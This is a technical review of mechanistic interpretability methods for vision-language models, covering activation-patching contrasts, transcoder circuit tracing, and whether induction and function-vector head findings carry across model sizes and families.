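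*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) provides a complementary test for tags that don't depend on content. When a prompt contains two pairs, the method subtracts the average vector for queries about the first pair and adds the average for queries about the second. If the model uses such tags, its answer should switch to the other pair. The method estimates these averages on half of the entities and tests them on the other half, so a switch can't come from reusing a particular word's vector. Applying this test to each Qwen VLM and its backbone would show whether the VLM depends less on such tags, without relying on the ratio at a single layer.

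## Designing interventions on images inside a vision-language model

Several of the missing tests described so far depend on activation patching, which needs two runs that differ in one fact and match in everything else. Such pairs are easy to make in the small model of Huang and colleagues, where each item is a single vector and a researcher can replace an item from one class with an item from another. The sequence keeps its 26 tokens and every label stays in its place, so any difference between the runs comes from the replaced item. But two photographs given to Qwen2.5-VL differ in far more than the object they show, and they may not take up the same number of tokens.

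### Lining up two runs

According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, the model resizes the height and width of every image to multiples of 28 pixels, the side of the square that one visual token covers. A small change in width therefore changes the number of tokens:

448 × 448 pixels: (448/28) × (448/28) = 16 × 16 = 256 tokens

476 × 448 pixels: (476/28) × (448/28) = 17 × 16 = 272 tokens

Text after the wider image comes 16 positions later in the sequence, so copying a state to the same position in the other run would put it on a different word. Positions within the image don't match either. The 256th visual token covers the bottom right corner of the square image but the bottom left corner of the wider one.

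If two photos take up different numbers of tokens, swapping them can shift the text that follows. This could ruin the path-patching test proposed earlier, which swaps the dog and bus photos but keeps the names in the same order. If the photos take up 256 and 272 tokens, the swap moves the first name by 16 token positions but doesn't move the second. Cropping all photos to the same size solves this, as does matching text tokens by their role in the prompt.

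Even when two photos are the same size, their contents may not line up, so a patch that shows a dog's ear in one may show grass in the other. Even in simple images, a token can carry information about more than its own patch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts shapes, using pairs of synthetic images. In one pair, the first image showed a rectangle and two squares, and the second showed only the rectangle. The rectangle was the same in both images, but copying its token from the first run into the second raised the count from 1 to 2 at two of the layers, and never to 3.

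Patching every token at once avoids the alignment problem but reveals little about the mechanism. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pairs of images that showed an object in its usual colour and in an altered one. At one layer, it replaced the full sequence of hidden states from the altered image with those from the usual image, and three models, including Qwen2-VL, switched their answers to the usual colour. But if a patch covers every position and the question is the same, the remaining layers repeat the computation from the usual image's run, so the switch is guaranteed and doesn't show which tokens carried the colour.

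*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses one image with two prompts and patches only the last token, so it doesn't need to align two images. Swapping only "dax" and "perpo" in an Open-MI prompt also avoids this alignment, provided the names have the same number of tokens. However, studying how the model matches the photos requires changing the photos.

### Noise, matched photographs and edits

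The simplest contrast keeps the photograph and adds random noise to its tokens. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this in four model families: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, InternVL3 and Llama-3.2-Vision. It added Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to all visual tokens at the decoder's input, which reduced accuracy to chance. It then restored one component at a time to its state in the clean run and measured the indirect effect

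IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The tokens line up perfectly because both runs use the same image.

Noise removes everything the image contained, so if restoring a component brings back the answer "dog", the component might carry the animal's identity or just the information that a recognisable object is present. Heavy noise can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. In Qwen3-VL, visual features also enter the first three decoder layers directly, so adding noise only at the input would leave those features clean.

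*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) replaces noise with pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled property. One pair shows a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, while others differ in an object's state or a person's facial expression. The model chooses between two answers given in the question. The paper patches text tokens, such as "puppy" in the question, so the image patches of the two photos don't have to line up.

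Golovanevsky and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older model that reads images through separate cross-attention layers. The early and middle feed-forward layers stood out when they used matched photographs, but only the last layer did when they used noise. They conclude that matched photographs are more reliable, partly because changing words in the question gave a similar pattern and earlier studies of language models had also pointed to the middle layers.

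The disagreement shows that the choice of contrast can change which layers seem important. Agreement with earlier studies is weaker evidence about which contrast is right, because the mechanism in these models is unknown. A better test would be to apply both kinds of contrast to a small transformer with a known circuit and see which one finds the heads already known to be necessary.

Matched photographs also differ in background, lighting and pose. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this matters little because image encoders recognise objects in many settings, but a patched state could still carry some of these differences. They got similar results with contrast images made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, although these images sometimes contained errors such as extra fingers. Their BLIP results cover only questions that the model answered correctly, which were just 16.1 per cent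 of the questions in the subject-verb-object dataset.

A more precise method is to edit only the relevant part of a photo. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite a question with one change, such as replacing "red" with "green". A segmentation model then found the object in the photo, and an image editor repainted only that region. The team checked the results by hand and discarded about 10 per cent of the edits because they had failed or changed something else.

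Wang and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B using 12,647 questions, focusing on those with yes/no answers. Both models linked objects to the text in about layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in about layers 9 to 15. The study also identified heads that helped the models answer. Removing the top ten lowered average accuracy from 84.7 to 82.3 per cent in LLaVA and from 87.0 to 82.3 per cent in InstructBLIP, while removing ten random heads changed it by at most 0.3 points.

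An edit can leave visible traces, and even a clean edit may change how the encoder represents unedited parts of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, four of the 32 layers let every patch attend to every other, so repainting a dog's collar can also change the vectors for the grass. V-SEAM restores only the tokens for the edited region, which in such an encoder could leave information about the new colour in other tokens.

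Wang and colleagues also kept only cases where the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This ensures that there is an effect to restore, but it excludes images where the model's answer stayed correct despite the edit. To score heads, they replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This average isn't a neutral replacement, because each head's output then passes through its own part of the output matrix W_O, where values from other heads have no particular meaning.

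For some questions, mirroring the image is enough, and it is a much simpler change. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrored photographs for questions whose answer is "left" or "right", and kept only pairs where the model answered both versions correctly. Mirroring preserves the photo's size and objects, and models did about equally well on both versions. It doesn't help with Open-MI, because it doesn't change which object the photo shows.

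For Open-MI, the photo swap from the path-patching test is probably the best contrast, because it needs no added noise or image editing. The swap also changes which category comes first, so researchers should run it with the names in both orders to distinguish a match between photos from a preference for the first or last example.

### Moving states between layers

All these contrasts copy a state into the same layer of another run. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) instead copied states from early layers into late layers of the same run, to test whether a model still needs to process a token after the early layers. They asked Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 28 layers, how many objects an image contained and overwrote the states in its last three layers with earlier ones, separately for text and image tokens. The intact model's logit for the correct answer was about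 15.8.

| Layers that supplied the states | Logit after patching text | Logit after patching images |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 2.03 | 16.42 |
| 5–7 | 1.82 | 15.49 |
| 7–9 | 1.01 | 15.40 |
| 10–12 | 2.29 | 15.49 |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that text needs processing throughout the network, while visual tokens are almost fully processed when they enter the decoder, and the model retrieves information from them in its late layers.

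The collapse for text doesn't by itself show that early layers lack a mechanism for the task, because a mismatch between layers could also cause it. During training, each layer adapts to the kind of vectors that the previous layer produces. A vector from layer 3 may have a different length from those that layer 26 normally receives, and it may represent the same information in different directions. The last layers could then fail to use an early state even if it contained everything they needed.

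The patched text tokens also include the position from which the model predicts its answer. Overwriting that position in the last three layers discards most of what the model has computed there. A text-only model would probably fail too, so the result is weak evidence about how text and images differ.

For visual tokens, the design favours the opposite result, an unchanged answer. Changing these tokens in the last three layers can affect the answer only if the text tokens still attend to them there. If the text tokens already hold the information needed for the answer, almost any replacement would leave it unchanged. Shanbhag and colleagues could check this by overwriting the visual tokens with late states from a different photograph. If the answer still didn't change, the original result would show only that the last layers make little use of visual tokens, not that those tokens need no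 further processing.

Their results for PaliGemma2-10B, a model with 42 layers, also count against the claim that text needs the full depth of the network. Copying text states from layers 2–6 into the last layers lowered the correct answer's logit by 16.70, but copying them from layers 18–22 lowered it by only 0.21. About halfway through this model, the text states evidently held the answer in a form the last layers could use.

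A single logit is also a weak measure, because only differences between logits affect the model's probabilities. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the reported loss fell from 19.57 to between 10 and 12 after the text patches, even though the correct answer's logit dropped sharply. A loss of 19.57 on the correct answer would mean that the intact model gave it a probability of about three in a billion, so the loss and logit columns probably refer to different targets. The difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers would be easier to interpret.

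### Shared keys, missing attention weights and long names

Even with a good pair of prompts, some features of Qwen2.5-VL and its software make interventions harder. One is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. The technical report lists the number of key-value heads per layer, and the number of query heads is the decoder's vector length divided by the head size of 128.

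| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads that share each key-value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64 | 8 | 8 |

In the 3B model, changing one stored key can change where half the heads in its layer attend, so a path-patching test of a single head needs a separate copy of the keys for that head.

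Another obstacle is that the fastest attention code doesn't return attention weights. In *Help me understand output_attentions*, a question on the Hugging Face forum about the speech model Whisper, a user notes that two common fast implementations, SDPA and FlashAttention, both refuse to output them. These methods save memory by not keeping the full table of weights. For the earlier prompt of 858 tokens, the 576 heads of Qwen2.5-VL-3B have

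858² × 576 ≈ 424 million

weights, or about 0.85 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the number quadruples when the prompt doubles in length. Researchers can use slower code that does return the weights. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the visual and text parts of a model can use different attention code, so the slower version need only run in the decoder. The induction score requires even less, because it uses only the attention from the last token. A researcher can calculate those 858 weights per head from the stored queries and keys.

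Patching takes much more computation than reading weights. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that every combination of layer and position needs another full forward pass. One pair of 858-token prompts in a 36-layer decoder would therefore take 30,888 passes, even without patching each attention head separately. Golovanevsky and colleagues needed 90 to 96 hours on one GPU for each of their LLaVA experiments. An Open-MI study would need far fewer passes if it patched only the names and the last token.

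Answers of several tokens make the effect harder to measure. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using answers of one token. An invented name such as "perpo" may need more, and the probability of the whole name is then

log P(t_1, …, t_n) = Σ_k log P(t_k | prompt, t_1, …, t_{k−1})

A longer name has more terms in this sum, so it can score lower regardless of the photos. If the two names start with different tokens, comparing the logits of those first tokens shows which name the model is more likely to output. If they share a first token, the token that distinguishes them comes later, and the intervention has to cover that position too. Using single-token names would avoid the problem.

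Patching can also miss an attention head's effect if it skips the prompt template's tokens. In LLaVA, Golovanevsky and colleagues first patched the heads' outputs at the correct answer's word in the question, and the largest average change in the logit difference was only 0.016. Patching them at the marker that opens the model's turn gave changes of up to 0.4. In Qwen2.5-VL's chat format, the last token before the answer also belongs to the template, so an Open-MI experiment should patch the template tokens as well as the names.

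### Tracing features instead of heads

Whole heads may be too coarse a unit for some questions. In BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues found a head that directed attention away from the named object in two datasets. In the third dataset, the same head reduced attention to uninformative patches that otherwise attract a lot of it. Knocking out such a head removes both functions. Patching or removing heads also doesn't show what the feed-forward blocks between them compute.

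Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, present an alternative that breaks the feed-forward blocks into learned features. They worked with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 decoder layers and turns every image into exactly 256 tokens, so images always take up the same number of places. For each layer, they trained a transcoder, a wide network that imitates the feed-forward block while using only a few features at a time. For an input x, it computes

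z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the 48 largest values and sets the others to zero. Each layer has 163,840 features, so each one can ideally stand for a single concept, such as the look of a planet. Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders on text, captioned photographs and questions about images, because transcoders trained only on text reproduced the feed-forward blocks less accurately.

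They then replaced the feed-forward blocks with the transcoders and built an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. They froze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they took on that prompt, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of *s* and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A feature's input (before its own nonlinearity) is the sum of these contributions. People then inspect the images and texts that activate each feature most, group similar features, and simplify the graph into a circuit.

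The clearest causal test used photos of Mars and Earth with the same unfinished sentence, "This is the planet". In the Mars run, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found for Earth. Later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth. This shows that the features can control the answer in this example, but the team judged its interventions by inspecting the outputs and gave no success rate over many prompts. Comparing the results with interventions on random features of similar strength would also help show whether the effect is specific to the chosen features, just as knocking out random heads does in head knockout experiments.

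Their account of a counting error has less support. The model answered five when shown a hand with six fingers. The main text says visual features for six were suppressed, but the appendix says the team couldn't find any feature for six in the graph. The graph contains a path from the image of a hand to features for five, which could explain the answer. This path doesn't show whether the decoder ignored the sixth finger or the vision encoder never represented it clearly.

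The replacement model's transcoders don't reproduce the feed-forward blocks exactly, so the graph contains uninterpreted error nodes for the remainder. Yang and colleagues don't break the vision encoder into features and only visualise its attention. They also ran their interventions on the replacement model, so the same changes would have to work in the original Gemma-3 before we could be confident that it uses these circuits.

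For Open-MI, the most serious omission is that a graph couldn't explain why a head attended to "dax" over "perpo", because the attention patterns are frozen. It could show only that information from "dax" reached the answer through that head. Where the head attends is the central step of an induction circuit, so researchers would still need path patching to explain it. Separately, features could help show whether the state at "dax" contains a general concept of a dog, details of the particular photo, or only its place in the list.

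The method also takes a lot of compute. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 graphics cards, and computing what activates the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took another 20 H100 hours. Even the word "seaotter" needed two graphs, because the model writes it as two tokens. Repeating this on Qwen2.5-VL would require new transcoders, so it makes sense to first narrow down the relevant layers and tokens with patching experiments, which take less compute.

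## Whether mechanisms hold across model sizes and families

Huang and colleagues studied individual heads only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Whether their results will hold in the 7B version, Qwen3-VL or another developer's VLM depends on how much mechanisms vary between models. Researchers have studied this variation for longer in text-only models, and that work also includes a rival explanation of ICL.

### Induction heads in 34 text-only models

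*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. It classed a head as an induction head if, on repeated random sequences, the head attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time and made that token more likely as the next output.

They measured ICL as the fall in prediction error (loss) over the course of a text, and not as accuracy on a task:

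ICL score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A more negative score means that the model benefits more from context. In every model with more than one layer, this score improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

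Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type of model.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention layers only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to ICL | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of ICL | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones. One argument for a common mechanism is that it is the simplest explanation for this trend. However, a second mechanism that gradually took over as models grew could also produce a smooth trend.

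### Circuits in the Pythia models

*Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of language models that suits this question unusually well. The models span several orders of magnitude in size, but they share an architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through training in models of different sizes. One circuit identifies indirect objects, as when a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual components changed, sometimes late in training, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Circuits in larger models had more components. The paper concludes that a circuit found in a small model can be informative about larger models.

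If the circuit has more heads in a larger model, repeating the Qwen2.5-VL knockout there by removing the top five should reduce performance less, so a smaller drop wouldn't show that the mechanism was missing. It would be fairer to remove the same share of heads, about seven of the 784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

A small model can also be unrepresentative because it performs badly on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models answered at least 92.9 per cent of the test items correctly. The smallest answered only 30 to 67 per cent correctly, and several measurements of its circuits differed from those of the other four. The two-layer model of Huang and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it performed well on its task.

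*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared previous-token heads across nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It measured every head's previous-token strength on sentences from ten English stories, using essentially the same method as Huang and colleagues. In all 36 training runs, strong previous-token heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and reached greater strength.

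The location of the heads was much less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others, and their relative depth was only loosely similar across model sizes. Trott concludes that the heads' timing is systematic, although their location is not.

The agreement on timing is probably a little weaker than it looks. The training curves for models of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, but any two curves that start near zero, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. Trott also had few checkpoints after step 1,000. He measured only attention, so the result doesn't show that the heads do the same work in each model.

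### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested the rival explanation, that certain heads carry a compact code for the whole task. Averaging such a head's output over many prompts for one task gives a vector that can make the model perform the task even when the examples in the prompt are useless. This average, or the sum of several, is called a function vector.

Suppose the examples pair words with their opposites and the query word hasn't appeared before. Literal induction doesn't help because there is no earlier occurrence to look up. A function vector could carry something like "give the opposite", which later layers would apply to the query.

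To score a head *a* on a task *t*, Yin and Steinhardt first computed its average output ā_t over normal prompts. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer taught the task, and measured how much the average output helped:

FV score = P(y | shuffled prompt, output of *a* set to ā_t) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

where *y* is the right answer. They did this in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them, with ten examples in each prompt.

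The induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate heads. In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

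Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by leaving the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads in place when they removed function-vector heads. They removed heads by mean ablation. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it a lot. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size.

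They found the opposite pattern when they used the loss-based measure of Olsson and colleagues. On this measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from their different definitions of ICL. Open-MI fits the few-shot definition, so Yin and Steinhardt's results are more relevant to Qwen2.5-VL.

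Induction heads and function-vector heads may also be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, and they suggest testing this by suppressing induction heads during training.

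The knockouts don't rule out a role for induction. The function-vector knockout spared only the top 2 per cent of induction heads, so it probably removed many heads with fairly strong induction behaviour, such as those at the 90th or 95th percentile. Both knockouts also left in place the heads that were in the top group for both scores. The experiment is good evidence that models can do without heads that specialise in induction, at least on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the heads they need never work by induction.

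### Strong induction scores without much dependence

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction by changing the training data. They trained language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text. In some runs, they mixed in short strings of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy that a model can predict only by induction. All runs at a given model size used equal compute.

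The copied strings increased induction activity, most clearly in the two smaller sizes, but didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy on 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series.

| Model | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With copied strings: induction heads removed | With copied strings: random heads removed |
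|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5B | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1B | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The models trained on ordinary text depended more on their induction heads than the models whose training had encouraged induction. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copied strings produced several heads that can replace one another. The 17 per cent gain from removing random heads shows that the numbers are noisy, but the difference was in the same direction at every model size.

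These results contradict Yin and Steinhardt less directly than they seem to. Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, so they may have removed function-vector heads as well. Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than random ones before they started sparing some heads from removal. The removals were also large, since taking at least one head per layer would have removed 12 of the smallest model's 144 heads, or 8 per cent.

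Huang and colleagues interpreted the rise in Qwen2.5-VL's induction scores during fine-tuning on Open-MI as refinement. Sabry and Belz's study counts against this inference because it shows that training can raise induction scores yet leave a model less dependent on its induction heads.

### A knockout to separate the two accounts

The Qwen2.5-VL knockout can't distinguish induction from function vectors, because Huang and colleagues selected heads by induction score without exempting any. The text-only results don't settle the question either, because many few-shot tasks, unlike Open-MI, don't involve copying a name from the prompt. Sabry and Belz cite an earlier study in which removing a few induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32 per cent on abstract pattern tasks, which look more like Open-MI.

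A function vector averaged over Open-MI prompts with different names couldn't specify "dax" or "perpo", but it could encode a more general instruction, such as to answer with one of the new names and not with "dog". Function-vector heads might then determine the kind of answer, while induction heads determine which name is given.

Scoring function-vector heads on Open-MI would require changing the method, because swapping the two names doesn't make a prompt uninformative. The model can learn the opposite pairing from the swapped prompt. Researchers could fix one pairing, with dogs always "dax" and buses always "perpo", and average each head's output over many such prompts. They would then insert the average into prompts that give the same names to unrelated objects, such as a chair and a boat, and end with a dog or a bus. A head that carries the pairing should raise the probability of "dax"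 for dogs and "perpo" for buses. Repeating this with other objects and names would test whether the result depends on the pairing chosen.

The top 2 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 576 heads is about 12 heads of each kind. The two accounts predict different effects on accuracy from knocking out these heads, compared with knocking out layer-matched random sets of the same size.

| Heads removed | If induction heads choose the name | If function vectors carry the pairing |
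|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | Much lower | About the same |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | About the same | Much lower |

The model should answer freely, because its mistakes could suggest what its function-vector heads do. If removing those heads made it answer "dog", they would seem to carry the general instruction, whereas if it gave the wrong invented name, they would seem to help select the name.

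Heads that rank high on both scores need a different test. Researchers could leave such a head in place but make it split its attention equally between the two names, keeping the total unchanged. An induction head helps by attending more to the right name, so this should push accuracy towards 0.50. If accuracy hardly changed, the head's contribution would have to come from something other than how it splits its attention between the names.

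### Counting in four vision-language models

Comparisons between VLM families mostly use finished models, which differ in many ways at once. *Counting Circuits* made one such comparison with pairs of simple images that differed only in the number of black dots, such as three and five. Each dot sat at the centre of the area that one visual token covers in Qwen2.5-VL, so the two images lined up exactly.

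For 100 pairs of images, *Counting Circuits* copied the states of a group of tokens from the run on one image into the run on the second, one layer at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed to the first image's count. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, copying all the image tokens reliably changed the answer before layer 15. In the earliest layers this is close to guaranteed, because hardly any information has left the image tokens yet. From layer 15, the effect of copying the image tokens fell sharply, while the effect of copying the prompt's last token rose to a peak at layer 23. The model evidently moves the count from the image tokens to the last token in about layers 15 to 22.

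Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same pattern, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not. Its image tokens also lost their influence in later layers, but the last prompt token didn't take over. *Counting Circuits* hypothesises that this part of LLaVA's circuitry remained underdeveloped in training.

LLaVA also counted the dots correctly in only 24 per cent of images, compared with 76 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 73 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Like the smallest Pythia model, it may look different because it often has no correct answer to route. Using only pairs that all four models count correctly would make the comparison fairer.

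The other three models are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B are both built on the language model Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-VL's backbone comes from the same developer. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* found that VLMs that share a backbone also tend to share the heads that find visual information. LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, which belongs to the Llama family. Counting ability and the backbone's origin therefore explain the results equally well. Testing a VLM that counts well and is built on Llama 3 would help separate the two explanations.

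In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect was concentrated in a few heads. Patching one head at a time gave 43 of the 784 heads an importance score above 0.05. Several heads in layers 16 to 22 attended mainly to the image. The three most important heads, all in layer 26, attended mainly to text, and their outputs often corresponded to the correct number.

Some of these "counting heads" have a broader function and also matter for other tasks. *Counting Circuits* used mean ablation to find the 20 most important heads for each task. Counting shared more than a third of its 20 heads with tasks that need reasoning, such as visual mathematics. Two random sets of 20 from the model's 784 heads would share about half a head on average (20 × 20 / 784). Colour recognition shared very few heads with the other tasks.

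### Locating objects in LLaVA and InternVL

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied how models produce the coordinates of a box around a named object. They compared the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 with InternVL3.5-8B.

To find the heads involved, they took 50 photographs and made a copy of each with the object painted out. They then ran the model on the edited photo and replaced one head's outputs with those from the original. The mediation fraction is the share of the lost performance that this restores:

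MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

P is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the correct answer is to the model, on the edited photo (base), in the patched run and on the original photo (source). A score of 1 means that patching a single head returns perplexity to its level on the original photo.

In all three models, a few heads had large values and most were near zero. The important heads clustered around layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe as early-to-middle and middle-to-late. The difference shrinks when we account for the number of layers. The clusters sit about 34 to 50 per cent of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and 44 to 61 per cent of the way through InternVL3.5-8B's 36. InternVL's heads still come later, but the two ranges overlap.

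The team then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero, which reduced localisation performance far more than removing the same number of heads with scores near zero. This control is weaker than removing random heads from the same layers as the highest-scoring ones, because heads with scores near zero are mostly outside the important layers.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested whether the same heads recognise and locate an object, and concluded that the two sets are largely distinct. Of the top 50 heads for each task, the two tasks shared 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 18 in InternVL. Both figures are less than half, but chance would give only two or three, so the overlap is also considerable.

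A further test revealed a difference between model families that the paper plays down. Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that a model treats an object's image tokens as a container: the outline determines the bounding box, however the tokens inside are arranged. If so, shuffling the tokens within the object should barely reduce localisation accuracy. These are the localisation scores in per cent.

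| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object's tokens replaced with an average | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Shuffling within the object lowered LLaVA's score only slightly but InternVL's by almost half, though the paper describes the effect as slight. One possible reason is that InternVL draws more precise boxes, which may depend on details inside the object, while the outline may be enough for the rough boxes LLaVA often draws. InternVL also receives each photo as an overview and, in many cases, several close-up tiles, which could make shuffling more disruptive. Whatever the reason, the container account fits LLaVA better.

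### Sorting the results by function, position and development

Trott proposes five ways a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The components may have the same function, sit in similar positions, develop at similar points in training, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the models' weights. The results above mostly concern function, position and development.

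| Finding | Function | Position | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads in Pythia | Same attention pattern, effect on answers untested | Varies between seeds and sizes | Very similar |
| Induction heads in text-only models | Same copying behaviour, but less important for few-shot accuracy in larger models | Mostly early-to-middle layers | Early in training |
| Indirect-object circuit | Same algorithm | Components change | Mostly stable once formed |
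| Counting in four VLMs | Same routing in three, not in LLaVA-1.5 | Middle-to-late layers in Qwen2.5-VL | Unknown |
| Locating objects in three VLMs | A few heads carry the effect, but shuffling harms only InternVL much | Somewhat later in InternVL | Unknown |

The sorting shows that the claims about VLMs have no developmental evidence behind them, so Trott's strongest result, on timing, has no counterpart for images. The sorting also prevents the common mistake of treating a change of layer as a failure to generalise. The text-only studies suggest that location is the least stable property, even between two training runs of the same model.

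Induction heads copy in the same way in small and large language models, but Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models rely on them much less for few-shot accuracy. Evidently, what a head does and how much the model relies on it can change separately. A transfer test on Qwen2.5-VL has to establish both, and attention scores are evidence only for what the head does.

The scheme also doesn't account for whether two models share inherited weights. In Trott's terms, the head overlap between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B is an extremely close match in position. But the overlap probably reflects inherited weights, so it doesn't suggest that a VLM with a different backbone would have those heads in the same places. Trott avoided this problem by comparing models that started from different random weights.

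If a new VLM uses a backbone that has already been studied, researchers can reasonably start with the heads that have the same numbers. If the backbone is unrelated, they should expect at most heads with a similar function and search every layer for them. In both cases they should repeat the knockout, because the new model may contain these heads but rely on others.
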